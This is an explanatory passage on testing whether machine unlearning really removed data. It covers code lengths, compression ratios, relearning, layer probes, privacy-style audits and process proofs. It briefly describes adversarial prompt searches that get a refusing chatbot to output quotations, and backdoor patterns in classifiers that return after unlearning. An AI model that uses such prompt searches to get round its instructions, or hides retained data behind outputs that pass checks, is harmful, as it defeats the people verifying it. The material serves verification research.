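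Schwarzschild and colleagues object that measures based on probability are too easy to alter. Rescaling a model's outputs can change every code length without changing its most likely answers. The objection holds for a single code length, but rescaling would also change the code lengths of matched controls, so a tester who scores both would notice the rescaling.

The compute needed for retraining is a bigger obstacle. A developer who had already retrained the model without the deleted data could release that model instead of unlearning. The full comparison is therefore most useful for testing an unlearning method on models small enough to retrain. For a large deployed model, developers have to use a reference model and matched controls as a rougher substitute. If unlearning worked, the number of bits the model saves relative to the reference model should be about the same for the deleted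 letter as for matched letters it never trained on.

### When the code is too long

Suppose the passage takes 900 bits after unlearning. If the code lengths of matched controls have risen too, the method has damaged the model's general ability. If they haven't, the model assigns this passage a far lower probability than a model never trained on it would, which is only possible if it still holds information about the passage. Anyone with a list of candidate passages and a reference model could then pick out the one somebody wanted deleted.

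If the unlearned model needs 60 bits for a ten-digit phone number instead of the usual 33, it makes the real number about 130 million times less likely than a typical one. In the test against 999 random alternatives, the real number would come last instead of first, which is just as unlikely by chance. A test of unlearning should therefore count both extremes as failures, which doubles the *p* for either to 2 in 1,000.

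Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, call this over-unlearning. They train several models from scratch without the deleted data and use the spread of these models' scores as a reference band. An unlearned model that scores above or below the band has failed to match retraining.

### Compressing what a model is supposed to have forgotten

The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) needs no retrained model, and Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed it partly as a way to monitor unlearning. In their simplest test, they left the weights unchanged and instructed Llama-2-7B-chat, a chatbot version of Llama 2, to abstain from giving famous quotations. The model refused when asked for one, so an ordinary completion test would have found no memorization. They then searched for short prompts and found a few tokens that made the model produce the quotation when added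 to the request.

The average ratios across five quotations were 4.74 and 6.54, one with the instruction and the other without. The paper is inconsistent about which is which, but every quotation had a ratio above 1 in both conditions. An instruction can't remove anything from the weights, so this is mainly a check on whether the measures still detect memorization. ACR does, but the completion test does not.

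A second test did change the weights. TOFU is a set of 200 invented author profiles with 20 questions and answers for each. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then used a standard method to unlearn 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model completed none of those answers exactly, but many of them still had a ratio above 1.

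That share is hard to interpret, as one answer shows. When asked about an author's parents after 20 steps, the model repeated the original sentence but changed the father from a real estate agent to an environmental scientist and the mother from a doctor to an architect. A model trained only on the other 95% of the profiles would also know this sentence pattern, so some of the deleted answers might have ratios above 1 in that model too. Comparing the two models' scores would show how much of the remaining compressibility is memory.

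In the best-known case, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich reported in 2023 that a version of Llama-2-chat had forgotten Harry Potter. It seemed to have forgotten when Schwarzschild and colleagues asked it ordinary questions in English, but it answered correctly in Russian. The correct answers took more bits to encode than before the unlearning, but still fewer than wrong answers. With prompts designed to make the model answer without hinting at the answer, the original model answered 57% of the questions correctly and the unlearned one 50%. The share of Harry Potter texts with a ratio above 1 hardly changed.

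A ratio above 1 doesn't prove memorization, but comparing the model before and after unlearning shows that the measure barely changed. The comparison lacks a model trained without any Harry Potter text, though it is hard to believe that such a model would score as high. One of the prompts that elicited the novels' text produced a well-known Dumbledore line and shared only the word "Harry" with it.

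### Content that comes back

The worked example simplifies a result that researchers have found repeatedly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned language models tend to recover removed content after further training on harmless data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes "forgotten" information from news articles re-emerging after a few further training steps. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), further training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on supposedly forgotten facts from 0% to over 60% in the worst case, even though the training did not include those facts. Some of that rise could come from the model regaining a general ability to answer this kind of question, so the comparison with a retrained model matters.

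The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slows the return of removed knowledge more than several older methods do, but the resulting model still resists it less than a retrained model does.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) is the closest match to the worked example, although it studies knowledge-graph embeddings rather than language models. These embeddings represent people, places and the relations between them as lists of numbers, which are used to rank possible facts. The facts in such a graph help to predict one another, so even a model retrained without certain facts can partly recover them as it trains on new ones. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave the unlearned and retrained models identical further training and counted only how much more the unlearned model recovered than the retrained one.

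Existing unlearning methods failed this test on every graph and type of model that Fazel and colleagues tried. In one case, the unlearned model initially ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the retrained model did, but after ordinary further training, its extra recovery was about as large as the original removal. Their proposed method cut the extra recovery of the best existing method for such graphs by 46% to 82%, which left 18% to 54% of it.

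Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers with a backdoor, where a planted pattern makes the network give a label chosen by an attacker. An edit to the network cut the pattern's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8% across pattern types. After one version of the edit, a single further training step brought the rate back up to between 76% and 100%. After the same step, the rate was 1% to 2% in a network that had never had the backdoor.

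### Checking the layers

A code length is a score calculated from a model's outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no such score can show that a trained network has lost the information, because another network could give identical outputs and still contain it. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, confirm in experiments that models can pass output-based checks even when their internal representations have not changed.

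Further training avoids part of this problem, because two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to the same update. Researchers can also examine the layers directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make small networks forget the digit 3, and compared each result with five networks retrained without any 3s. Almost every method reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the methods by their outputs.

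The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activity as input. Probes could partly recognize 3s even in the retrained networks, because a 3 resembles digits those networks were trained on. The goal was therefore to match the retrained networks' probe scores, but none of the approximate methods did so on every probe. Some left too much information about the digit, and others removed too much.

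Zhou and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a retrained model. It compares the original and unlearned networks' internal representations of the forgotten images, and does the same for an equal number of matched images that the network was supposed to keep. Four measures describe the change in each image's representation:

- which units respond most strongly
- how far the representation as a whole has moved
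- whether its nearest neighbours are still the same images
- how closely similar images still surround it.

The check then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "kept" many times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The claim of unlearning passes only if the second-largest of the four effects exceeds that level, so one odd measurement cannot make it pass.

Across three image datasets and six unlearning methods, the check correctly accepted 98.9% of deletions of a whole class and 94.9% of deletions of individual images. It also rejected over 99% of the models that only gave the expected outputs. But Zhou and colleagues count an acceptance as correct whenever someone actually ran an unlearning method, however much it removed, so the high acceptance rates don't show that the data was fully removed. One of the six methods is SalUn. In the backdoor experiments by Bhattacharjee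 and colleagues, a simplified version of SalUn suppressed the planted pattern in the network's outputs but left it recoverable from the internal features.

The check also often accepts incomplete deletions. When Zhou and colleagues carried out only three-quarters of each request, 84% of the class deletions and 65% of the image deletions still passed. A pass is therefore good evidence that the unlearning affected the right data, but much weaker evidence that the removal was complete. They tested the check only on image classifiers. It also requires the original model, the unlearned model and a trustworthy way to read the internal representations of both, which a charity's client is unlikely to get.

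### Auditing an unlearning algorithm

Certified unlearning puts a number on how far the result may differ from retraining. The definition adapts the inequality of differential privacy. For every possible set of data to forget and every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both 0, unlearning is exact. Unlike differential privacy, this guarantee covers only the difference that remains after a deletion. (In the general definition, any procedure that uses only the remaining data can take the place of ordinary retraining.)

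Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such claims by calculating a lower bound on ε. In their main experiment on methods without a guarantee, they set aside 4,500 images from CIFAR-100 and randomly chose half of them. They trained a network on the chosen half and the other training images, then applied the unlearning algorithm to the chosen half. An auditor with access only to the resulting network had to guess which of the 4,500 images were in the chosen half and which had never been used in training. The auditor guessed for 3,000 images and could skip the rest.

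After perfect unlearning, about half of the guesses would be right. The further the success rate rises above half, the larger ε must be, and the auditor can state this lower bound with 95% confidence. Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeated the test on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, using the lines of particular characters as the data to forget.

| Method | Guarantee | Lower bound on ε, CIFAR-100 | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare |
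|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Holds for neural networks | About 0 | Not tested |
| Hessian-based update | Holds only for simpler (convex) problems | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the remaining data | None | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training against the forgotten data | None | 79.5 | 0.17 |

The Hessian-based method has a proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training can settle. Neural network losses aren't convex, and the method had the highest bound in the table. Training against the forgotten data was almost undetectable on Shakespeare but easy to detect on CIFAR-100, so passing on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will pass on another. Judged by ordinary accuracy, training against the forgotten data looked fairly good on CIFAR-100, with 59% on the forgotten images and 54% on new ones.

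These values of ε cover the whole forgotten set, so they aren't directly comparable to the ε of 8 that still gave one phone number some protection. A bound of 79.5 is about 115 bits, or an average of 0.03 bits for each of the 4,500 images. The audit proves that the algorithm leaves detectable traces of the set, but the bound alone doesn't show that anyone could confidently identify a particular image as deleted.

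A lower bound near zero doesn't confirm a guarantee either. The bound for model clipping was about 0 even when its certified ε was 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything meaningful. The method may unlearn much better than its proof shows, or the audit may be too weak to detect what remains of the data. On simple convex problems, Sarmasarkar and colleagues got lower bounds much closer to the certified values, which suggests that their audit is reasonably sensitive there.

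The audit also requires a lot of access and computation. For the methods without guarantees, the auditor trained and unlearned a network 50 times for calibration and another 10 times for the test. This is feasible for small networks but not for a frontier language model.

### Evidence from the process

Training data is easy to unlearn exactly in some models. One example is a model that predicts the average of its training numbers and stores their sum and count. If the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, the sum is 15 and the prediction is 5. To unlearn the 9, the developer subtracts it from the sum and lowers the count to 2. The prediction becomes 3, exactly as if the model had been trained only on 2 and 4.

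Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers on this principle, with features fixed in advance and a final layer that depends on the data mainly through stored sums. For 2,400 deletion requests, subtracting the deleted images' contributions from those sums and rechecking a few borderline decisions gave the same model as retraining, up to rounding error. The method loses accuracy with hand-designed features, classifying only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Features from a large pretrained network raise that to about 98%, but the method can't delete anything from the pretrained network itself.

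A more general approach, called SISA, divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. Deleting data then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it.

With any of these methods, the evidence that data has been unlearned comes from the procedure. Even exact unlearning can reveal who asked for it. Someone who has the model from before and after a deletion can guess that a passage was deleted if its description length rose from 60 bits to 380. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this risk for their own classifiers and found that an attacker with both versions could rank a deleted record above one that was not deleted in 89% to 98% of comparisons.

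Suppose the training numbers are 2, 4 and 6, and the owner of the 4 wants it removed. The average is 4 with or without it, so the finished model is identical either way, and nobody can tell by inspecting the model whether it used the 4.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that neural networks have the same problem. Different batches of examples can change the weights in almost exactly the same way, so training with or without a certain example can produce the same network. If unlearning only required weights that could have come from training on the remaining data, a developer might satisfy the definition without changing the network.

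A log of the training run isn't enough to verify unlearning, because more than one set of examples could have produced the same sequence of weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm. A developer can therefore claim only to have run a particular algorithm, and an outsider has to be able to check that claim. Certified methods need the same check, because their guarantees don't apply if the developer ran something else.

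Under this argument, the weights cannot prove that data has been unlearned, but they can still provide evidence that it has not. Suppose a model that has supposedly unlearned a woman's random phone number encodes it in 2 bits instead of 33. Training on some selection of other data might, in principle, produce the same weights. But if the developer had fixed the retraining procedure without reference to her number, the probability of saving 31 bits on it by chance would be at most one in two billion. The difficulty that Thudi and colleagues identify arises when the developer can choose the other data to fit the existing weights. A tester should therefore require the developer to fix the retraining procedure in advance, and can then use code lengths to refute a false claim of unlearning.

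To support a true claim of unlearning, the developer needs evidence about the process that produced the model. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it ran a specified program on specified data. Unlike any test of the finished model, such a proof would also cover information that no known prompt or decoder can extract.

But it would cover only the data that someone had listed. In the backdoor experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that the defender had found 10% of the altered training images. Retraining without those images completely removed everything on the list, but the planted pattern still worked 76% to 100% of the time because the other 90% of the altered images were still in the data. The same could happen with the client's letter if a colleague had pasted most of it into a report. The developer could prove that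 the new model never used the letter, yet the model might still encode it in 70 bits when comparable unseen letters take nearly 400. The short code length would then be the first sign that a copy had stayed in the data.
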